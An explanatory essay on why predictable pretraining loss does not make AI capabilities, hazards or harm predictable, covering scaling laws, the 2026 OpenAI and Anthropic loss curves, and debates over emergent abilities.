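# Why predictable training loss does not make AI risk predictable

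## The four things people try to predict: loss, scores, hazards and harm

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. Before paying to train a model, developers can estimate how well it will predict text using a scaling law, a fitted formula based on the model's size, the amount of training text and the computing power. Governments and safety researchers would like similar forecasts of danger. They want to know, early enough to act, whether next year's models will help somebody break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen.

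A public dispute began in late 2026 over whether the first kind of forecast yields the second. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should agree on limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's figures and some drawbacks of the idea. Both use text prediction to measure something else. Kaplan says he wants to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight.

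### Loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that follows in an existing text, then adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. Training repeats this step over a large body of text. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) puts the scale at hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and hundreds of terabytes of data.

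Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts. For one token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came, a number that people in the field also call surprise. Suppose a test text has only two tokens, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.25 the first time and 0.5 the second. The surprises are 1.39 and 0.69, and their average, 1.04, is the cross-entropy loss on that text. In general, for a text of N tokens:

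loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each actual token)

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing among ten equally likely options. In the example it is e^1.04, or about 2.8. If further training raises the first probability to 0.5 as well, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to exactly 2, equivalent to a coin flip at every token. "Log-perplexity", the term in OpenAI's charts, is another name for the loss.

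Pachocki prefers to describe this as compression, which is mathematically equivalent. An ideal code uses two bits for a token with probability 0.25 and one bit for a token with probability 0.5, so the improved predictions shorten the compressed two-token text from three bits to two.

The test text has to be new to the model, since otherwise a model could score well by memorizing. The loss is averaged over tokens, so it also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. If the word that received 0.25 is split into two halves that receive 0.5 each, the loss per token on that word drops by half, although the word is just as surprising. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit.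 The loss also counts every token, useful or not. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extremely capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite.

### Pretraining and post-training

Everything above describes pretraining, the first stage of training and the one that uses the most text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Nolfi writes that in 2023 this included further training on instructions paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network learns which answers people prefer and the model learns to produce them. Kaplan explains that by 2026 the reinforcement learning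 stage also teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that perplexity misses "at least half the picture".

Nolfi explains that training a model to predict text produces useful abilities indirectly. To guess what a character in a story will say next, it helps to work out what the character wants and which events the character has heard about, so training that rewards good guesses also rewards that kind of reasoning. Nolfi suggests that a model that only learns to predict human writing should therefore not develop abilities unknown to humans, though it might exceed people at the abilities it has. Nolfi contrasts this with trial-and-error learning, as in the Go program AlphaZero, where no such limit applies. Reinforcement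 learning is trial-and-error learning, so any reassurance the argument gives about base models does not extend to models that have been through much post-training of this kind.

### Scores, thresholds and harm

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a model's benchmark score is the share it completes. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, is a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index that Kaplan plots next to loss, combines many benchmarks into one number. Any score depends on both the model and how it is tested, because better prompts, extra tools or a little more training can bring out abilities that a plain test misses. Researchers call the effort to bring out these abilities elicitation.

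A hazard threshold is a level of dangerous ability, written down in advance, at which a developer or government promises to act. For example, a company might write that if a model can guide someone without laboratory training through making a known pathogen, it will delay release until certain safeguards are in place. Evaluators can't test this directly by having people make pathogens, so they use substitute tests and judge from the results whether the model has reached the threshold. Because a model either reaches the threshold or doesn't, a two-point gain in its score can matter a great deal near the threshold and not at all far below it.

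Harm is damage that occurs in the world, and it is the hardest of the four to define. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, call a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. They consider how people deploy and use the system as well as its technical properties, but they leave out intentional harm and expressly set no criteria for what counts as harm. Here, harm includes harm from misuse, because criminals who deliberately use a model are a large part of what governments worry about. The lack of criteria is harder to fix, since harm, unlike loss, has no agreed unit.

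### The inference

People rarely spell out the step from predictable loss to predictable danger. Written in full, it goes like this:

1. Developers can predict a model's loss from its training inputs (size, data and computing power).
2. They can predict its benchmark scores from its loss.
3. They can predict from its scores which hazard thresholds it will cross.
4. They can predict the harm it will do from the thresholds it has crossed.

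Therefore developers can predict harm from training inputs.

The conclusion depends on all of these steps. If loss did not determine scores, a company could predict next year's loss to three decimal places and still not know what the model could do. If every step held except the one to harm, the company would know that a model could help with a cyberattack, but not whether anyone would launch one or whether it would work. High accuracy at one step does not make up for failure at another. Even if each of the four predictions were right nine times in ten, with independent errors, all four would be right only about two times in three.

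Some methods forecast scores without first predicting loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods of forecasting the benchmark scores of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. Some were "one-step" methods, which predict a score directly from computing power or release date. Others first forecast an intermediate number, such as a general measure of performance across benchmarks. Skipping the loss is reasonable because computing power is also used for post-training. But these methods predict only scores, so forecasters would still have to get from scores to hazards and from hazards to harm.

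Laws often skip more steps. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that the rules then in preparation in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that scaling up pretraining was the path to more advanced abilities. A rule that singles out models by training compute jumps from loss to hazards or harm. Such a rule can be sensible, but it assumes that the steps in between hold at least roughly.

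The loose links between loss, scores, hazards and harm can support a weak inference that bigger models are on average more able, and that more able models give people more to worry about. They can't support the strong version, which predicts which abilities will appear, how large the danger will be and when it will come. The two are easy to confuse because people use the same word for both. Nolfi writes that a model's "performance" follows a scaling law, meaning its prediction error, but a reader may well take it to mean skill. An essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, from about 2024, made the same complaint about "better". It argued that scaling laws measure only the fall in perplexity, which matters little to users, and that no comparable law covers the appearance of new abilities. The essay also suggested that developers might be near the end of useful scaling. That suggestion has aged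 badly, but the complaint about the word does not depend on it.

### Forecasts with dates and without

A scaling law predicts roughly what loss a developer will get if it trains with a given amount of compute and a given recipe (the architecture, data mixture and training method). It doesn't predict when that will happen. Forecasting that a company will have a model that good by June also requires guesses about budgets, chip supplies, better recipes and the company's schedule.

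*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A forecast that extended the earlier trend by date would have been badly wrong about 2026. That alone doesn't refute a scaling law for any fixed recipe, because the recipe or the spending may have changed. The same caution applies to Pimpale and colleagues' methods. Those that predict from computing power are conditional on how much is used, while those that predict from release date work only as long as the field's pace stays the same.

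In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2, the same as the coin flip in the example above, though measured on OpenAI's own code and not on ordinary prose. He ties the forecast to a level of loss, gives no date, and writes that he does not know what the capabilities will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said more harshly that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level on that chart.

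Forecasting a future model is also different from measuring a finished one. Once a model exists, developers can measure its loss and test scores directly, so accurate tests are no evidence that anyone could have forecast the results. Testing can also miss abilities, and Pachocki concedes that developers may not yet be testing for the ones he expects. No test can measure harm before release, so developers have to estimate it or observe it once the model is in use.

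### The problem as stated in 2022

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic gave the first full statement of the problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They acknowledged that other researchers had already made the separate points, and described their contribution as bringing them together. They argue that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable abilities, inputs and outputs. A specific ability can appear abruptly as models grow. Users can type anything, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask about them. Outputs vary even when the question stays the same.

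Scaling laws let a company work out what a given improvement will cost, which "de-risks" the investment, in the paper's term. Most speculative research can't offer that assurance. Scientific interest and prestige also encourage development. On this view, predictable loss contributes to harm as well as failing to predict it, because it speeds up the building of models whose consequences their builders can't foresee.

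AI models are unpredictable in more than one way. Abrupt abilities make forecasting hard because developers don't know what the next model will do. Open-ended inputs make models hard to measure as well as to forecast. Even after training, the paper warns, creators and users may be unaware of most of what a model can do. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on OpenAI's GPT-3, found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, because the game gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

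They also mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced hateful language after it was released without proper scrutiny. Tay is a problem for the last premise because hazard thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody thought to write down. Tay did harm even though no plausible list of thresholds would have included it.

The paper's examples come from models of its time, mainly GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's own models of up to 52 billion parameters. These mostly continued text or answered questions, and did not work through long tasks on their own as agents do now. The thesis may still be right about the models of 2026, but those examples can't show that. Kaplan, one of the paper's authors, calls loss "an excellent research tool" in his reply to Pachocki four years later, but lists three drawbacks of using it as the basis for a limit.

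## How predictable the loss itself is

The step from training inputs to loss has the best record of the four, and researchers worked out the basic formulas years before the current dispute. The best-known early one comes from an OpenAI team that included Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers (the type of network behind almost all large language models), varied their size and the amount of text, and plotted the loss. When the models had plenty of text, the points followed a power law:

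loss ≈ (N₀ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant from the fit. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a 16% drop whether the starting model has ten million parameters or a billion. The matching exponent is 0.095 for training text and 0.050 for total compute, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

A pure power law can't hold forever, because it falls towards zero and no model can predict text perfectly. Nothing in the first chapter of a novel settles what the author will call a character in the second. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

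L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text.
- N is the number of parameters. A sets how much a limited size costs, and a sets how fast that cost shrinks as the model grows.
- D is the number of tokens of training text, and B and b do the same job for limited text.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reports results from more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. It fits their loss with the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

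### A worked example

The DeepMind team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The model's limited size adds 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, to the predicted loss. The limited training text adds 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. With the floor of 1.69, the predicted loss is about 1.94.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, because training runs every token through the whole model. Multiplying both N and D by ten takes about a hundred times as much compute.

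| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Both times 10 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Both times 100 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000× | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |
| Smaller model, more text | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 1× | 0.183 | 0.086 | 1.96 |

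Using a hundred times the compute lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, which lowers perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1. Another hundredfold increase lowers the loss only to 1.75. Each increase roughly halves the distance to the floor, so the gains are very regular but take very large amounts of compute.

The last row is closer to what companies now do. It uses the same compute as Chinchilla on a model a tenth of the size, and the loss is only about 0.02 worse. The smaller model is much cheaper to run, which matters when a company has hundreds of millions of users and also runs the model constantly during reinforcement learning. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that developers overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times relative to the Chinchilla optimum for this reason. So companies choose their loss partly based on running costs.

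### How good the predictions are

The best public test of a forecast made in advance is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code by extrapolating from smaller models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The extrapolation is impressive, but it depended on using the same methods for the smaller models and GPT-4.

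Under the 2020 law, a developer with a growing budget should spend most of it on a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each training step changes the parameters, because the 2020 team had not matched it to the length of each run. Neither group's formula includes the schedule, yet it changed developers' conclusions about how to spend very large sums.

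The constants are also less certain than their decimals suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data points recovered from the DeepMind plots and found that the published constants fitted those points badly. Their fit puts the floor at about 1.82. With their constants, the hundredfold increase in the example lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89, a drop of about 0.09, compared with 0.12 under the original constants. That difference is big for a company deciding whether to pay for the run, but it hardly matters to the general claim that loss is predictable, since both fits give smooth curves of the same shape.

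### What has to stay fixed

The formula has only two inputs, N and D. Its five constants depend on everything else, including the architecture, the learning-rate schedule, the mixture of training text and the test text, so they have to be fitted again if any of these changes.

The floor also depends on the test text. OpenAI's base models have losses below 1 on the company's own code, far under DeepMind's floor of 1.69. That floor doesn't apply to code, which is easier to predict than ordinary web text because it is repetitive and follows strict rules.

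A better training recipe shifts the whole curve, so the developer gets the same result for less compute. Researchers state such gains as multiples, so a recipe with a twofold gain needs half the compute to match the old one. Patel and Han tried to find out how much of the gain comes from better text and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly documented model recipe and a public collection of text. The model recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ran from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens of web pages popular on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more heavily filtered. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text from different years, so that a 2019 model could learn from 2025 text and vice versa.

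At the largest scale tested, better text gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain. A simple additive formula explained 88% of the variation in results, so the new text helped old models about as much as new ones. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, a little less than a doubling each year. On the DeepMind curve, a 44-fold gain lowers the loss by about 0.1, nearly as much as the hundredfold increase in the example.

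That conversion into loss is only a rough guide to size, because Patel and Han did not measure loss. They used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since comparing loss on one fixed text would have been unfair to models that learned from different kinds of text. Their biggest runs also used about 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla. They think better text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also argue that efficiency understates the value of model research, much of which made very large training runs possible by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. So the 12-to-3.7 split probably doesn't carry over to the models that regulators worry about. The finding that recipes improved a lot, year after year, seems more reliable.

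The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, many of them far less, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability. Anthropic can still predict the loss of a large run by training a few small models with each new recipe and fitting new constants, but an outsider has neither the recipe nor the constants.

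### OpenAI's curve

The figures that Pachocki published in November 2026 are the longest record of this kind from any company. They cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Loss then stayed nearly flat, at 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for the model behind o3. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, reached 0.876, but Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was still close to GPT-4's level. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. By November 2026 it was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased internal model.

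Cotra and Denain left out the internal model and fitted two straight lines to the remaining data, with the break between them in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This ratio depends a good deal on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

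Nine months at the later rate bring as much progress as five years at the earlier rate. Someone who extended the 2022–2025 trend in January 2026 would have expected the loss that GPT-6.2 reached in November to arrive only in the 2030s.

The chart plots loss against the date, though, so it can't test a law about compute. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, noticed this the day OpenAI published the chart, and in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) he asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, several quite different explanations fit the same 13 points.

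### Explanations for the acceleration

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI fell behind on scaling and then caught up. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" in *gw's Shortform* and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and then do a few larger runs with computing power it already had. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would be enough time for this, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened.

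The numbers give this story some support. The curve already had a steep drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it looks as much like a series of steps as a line with a bend in it. Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 fall only brought OpenAI back to the level it had reached a year earlier with a larger model. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2, the loss fell about 0.066 a year, which is three times the old rate rather than seven. But catching up on size alone probably can't explain the rest. GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o and its loss was 0.028 lower, while GPT-6.2 lowered the loss by another 0.115. Either OpenAI increased its compute enormously or the recipe got much better, and gw's account allows for both. Pachocki seems to credit the recipe, since he writes that OpenAI could see "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining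 advancements" as soon as 2027.

A more worrying explanation is that AI systems are now speeding up the research behind those recipes. The best evidence comes from a different company, Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research there. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. One plausible mechanism is automated testing of training text. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in that text are the sort that automated researchers could find by training on different mixtures and seeing which works best.

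Still, this is weak evidence about OpenAI's loss. METR measured benchmark performance, not loss. Its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the research behind the first models after the February 2026 break in OpenAI's curve must date from 2025, and METR thinks other factors mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025. AI assistance therefore seems more likely to explain the later part of the fall than its start.

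The acceleration might also be partly a product of the measurement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) called cl100k. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to o200k, which has about twice as many possible tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text with fewer, longer tokens, so the loss per token is higher. If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code (an invented figure), a model no better than GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of GPT-4's 0.91, a difference equal to more than two years of progress at the old rate. The switch could therefore have hidden real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make the early line too flat and the ratio of seven too large. But the 2024 switch could not have caused the drop in 2026. A tokenizer change could only explain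 that drop if OpenAI had switched again, to shorter tokens.

OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but says it's possible. The choice of sample probably doesn't explain a fall this large, because every model was tested on the same text and an unusually easy sample would have helped all of them. Testing on code seems a bigger problem. Raschka mentions that some of the gains from pretraining may come from working out how much code to train on. If OpenAI put more code into its 2026 training mixtures, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on text in general, and part of the "acceleration" would be specialization in code.

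### Anthropic's curve

Data from another company, Anthropic, are a useful check because it has its own tokenizer, test text and training mixture. Anthropic's curve also goes down, but with a much less obvious bend. 机器之心 lists values of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was at 0.250 in April 2026, Opus 5.5 at 0.243 in September, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, at 0.237. Three unreleased internal models were at 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

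For released models, 机器之心's own figures look less steep than the plunge it describes in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, and at about the same rate from Mythos Preview in April to Opus 5.5 in September. The speed-up appears mainly in the internal models, whose loss fell by 0.013 in three months. This speed-up may be sharper than these averages suggest if the loss stayed at 0.279 for most of 2025, but 机器之心 gives no values for that period. Techkoll reports a similar reading from METR, that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to METR, part of the difference may come from OpenAI's flat years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling.

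This is modest evidence against a pure artifact in OpenAI's test, and it fits gw's story fairly well. If AI-assisted research were the main cause of the bend, we would expect a clear bend at Anthropic too, since METR found AI assistance at work there. But the two companies may have used that assistance differently, and much of it could have gone into post-training, which doesn't affect the loss.

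*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 is less than a third of GPT-6.2's 0.761, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic's base models predict text three times better. The percentage declines, 24% for Claude since Claude 1 and 23% for OpenAI since GPT-3.5, aren't comparable either, because the lowest possible loss on each company's test text is unknown and probably different. A 23% fall could be most of the possible improvement on one text and a small part of it on another.

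### What data would settle it

Knowing the training compute for each base model would help most. If the losses of OpenAI's 13 models lay on one smooth curve when plotted against compute, catching up on scale would be enough to explain 2026. If the newer models lay well below the curve that fits the older ones, the recipe must have improved. Outsiders can't settle this from the loss alone, because the compute an unchanged recipe would need depends on the floor. Suppose the distance to the floor halves with each hundredfold increase in compute, as in the worked example. Going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2's 0.761 with an unchanged recipe would then take about 70 times the compute if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, but about six times if it is 0.3.

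OpenAI could also run Patel and Han's experiment on its own recipes, training small models with the 2024 and 2026 recipes at equal compute. This would take little compute compared with a full training run. Publishing the loss per character instead of per token would remove the tokenizer problem. Testing all 13 models on several kinds of text, including prose written after the newest model finished pretraining, would show how much of the fall in loss is specific to code.

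None of this would distinguish AI-assisted research from two years of delayed human research, because both would show up as a better recipe. Telling them apart would require knowing when OpenAI's researchers found each improvement and how much AI systems contributed. METR had unusual access to that kind of record at Anthropic, but still reported that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

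### A level of loss without a date

All of these explanations are compatible with an accurate scaling law for each training recipe, but they leave it very uncertain when models will reach any given loss.

The date when OpenAI reaches Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.7 depends heavily on the rate of progress. Its internal model was at 0.732 in November 2026. At METR's later rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would enter the window in about two and a half months and reach its lower edge by March 2027. At the rate from 2022 through 2025, it would enter in spring 2028 and reach the lower edge in spring 2029. With a good scaling law, OpenAI could estimate roughly how much compute each level needs with its present recipe, and the law would be equally accurate at either rate.

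Companies can also change the date on purpose. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay doesn't change the loss Anthropic can expect from a given run, but any earlier forecast of when the model will arrive is now off by at least six weeks.

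## Why a smooth average can hide sudden changes in single abilities

Loss is an average over every token in a test text, so it can fall smoothly while the loss on some tokens changes abruptly. This is a problem for forecasters even in the easiest case, where the developer keeps the same training recipe and does no post-training.

### The arithmetic of a rare skill

Suppose a skill, such as doing sums, matters for one token in 10,000. A small model has a loss of 5 on those tokens, so it gives the right token a probability of less than 1%. A larger model has a loss of 1, which is a probability of about 37%. The larger model is much more useful for doing sums, but if nothing else changes, the overall loss falls by only 4/10,000, or 0.0004. The losses for OpenAI's models have three decimal places, so rounding would usually hide a change this small. At the slow pace of 2022 through 2025, OpenAI's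 loss fell by about that much every week.

A skill like this can still be common in absolute terms. It would come up about 140 million times in Chinchilla's training text.

Some researchers think a smooth loss curve is the sum of a very large number of small jumps that happen at different times, an idea its proposers call the quantization model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this idea. As an invented example, suppose a model can learn 250 skills, each worth 0.0004 of loss, or 0.1 in total. Halfway through training, it has an even chance of having learned each one, independently of the others. The expected number learned is 125, with a standard deviation of about 8. A forecaster could then predict the fall in loss quite well, at 0.05 give or take 0.003, but would do no better than chance at predicting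 whether the model had learned any particular skill. This relies on the skills being independent. If many of them needed one shared mechanism, the model would learn them together and the loss would show a visible step.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this point for the task of copying a string of bits. If a transformer can copy arbitrarily long strings of zeros with near-certainty, then at some length there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost no effect on its loss. In the paper's tests, that string was all zeros except for a 1 at the end. In a long enough string, the last bit hardly affects the model's calculation, so the model outputs only zeros and gets one bit wrong. If it gives the final 1 a probability of 0.001, the loss on that bit is 6.9, but this adds only 0.007 to the average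 over a thousand bits. The pattern appeared in a small model trained only on copying and, more noisily, in Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters.

### Sudden gains in early models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability.

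Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion model got 8% right and the 175-billion model 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a little better than guessing, while the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. For a group of Google models that write computer programs, doubling the size from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters raised the share of programs that solved a given problem from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

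They compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. They also admit that it isn't clear when or why the jumps happen.

The examples are less sudden than they look on a graph. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model is 13 times the size of the 13-billion-parameter one, and addition may have improved steadily between those sizes. Anybody watching addition could also have taken the smaller model's 8% accuracy as a warning. But that score gave little indication that the larger model would reach 80%, which a company would have wanted to know when deciding whether to pay for it.

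### An ability nobody was testing for

Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models on predicting whether people who have been arrested will reoffend, a task nobody was using them for. They oppose this use and chose it because the harm is so obvious. Their data covered more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, each with a risk score from a program called COMPAS. They gave Anthropic's models a short description of each defendant and asked for a prediction.

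Accuracy rose with model size, reaching 63% for the largest language model, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Racial bias also grew with size. Both systems were more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones. A fair system would have a ratio of 1 between the two error rates. The ratio was 1.92 for COMPAS, while for the largest language model it was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race. But the language model made fewer of these errors overall. With race included, it wrongly flagged 30% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend, compared with 45% for COMPAS.

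The bias rose smoothly, without a jump, once models passed about 12 billion parameters, so a forecaster with the results for smaller models could have extended the trend. But nobody had plotted this trend, because nobody had trained the models for this task or thought of it as something they could do. Ganguli and colleagues also found that the toxicity of the models' text rose smoothly with size even as loss fell. Developers can track trends like these, and some of the jumps, if they know what to look for.

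### The scoring-rule objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of the reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. A test of addition usually gives a point only if every digit is right. Suppose an answer takes L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent. Then:

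chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L

In terms of the loss per step, this is e^(−L × loss). For an answer with 30 steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.3 | 74% |

The middle columns improve steadily. The last column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, so on a graph of exact answers alone the ability seems to appear suddenly.

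They checked this by testing GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to make the answer right, the improvement was smooth. They also wrote more test questions and found that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, did better than chance. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will usually get zero on a test of 100 questions.

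Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point for an exact match, and the other gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed jumps under the second rule, the jumps disappeared with a score that changes gradually with the probabilities. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, presented the paper as good news and suggested that people could "perhaps" stop worrying about the unpredictability of larger models.

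### When only the whole answer counts

Someone who uses a model to break into a server needs every step to work, and 27 correct commands out of 30 may achieve nothing. The last column of the table is the one that matters to this person. Even if accuracy per step improves smoothly, a modest improvement takes the attacker from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Longer tasks need better models before this happens. Over 300 steps, 99% accuracy per step gives a 5% chance of success, and 99.9% gives 74%.

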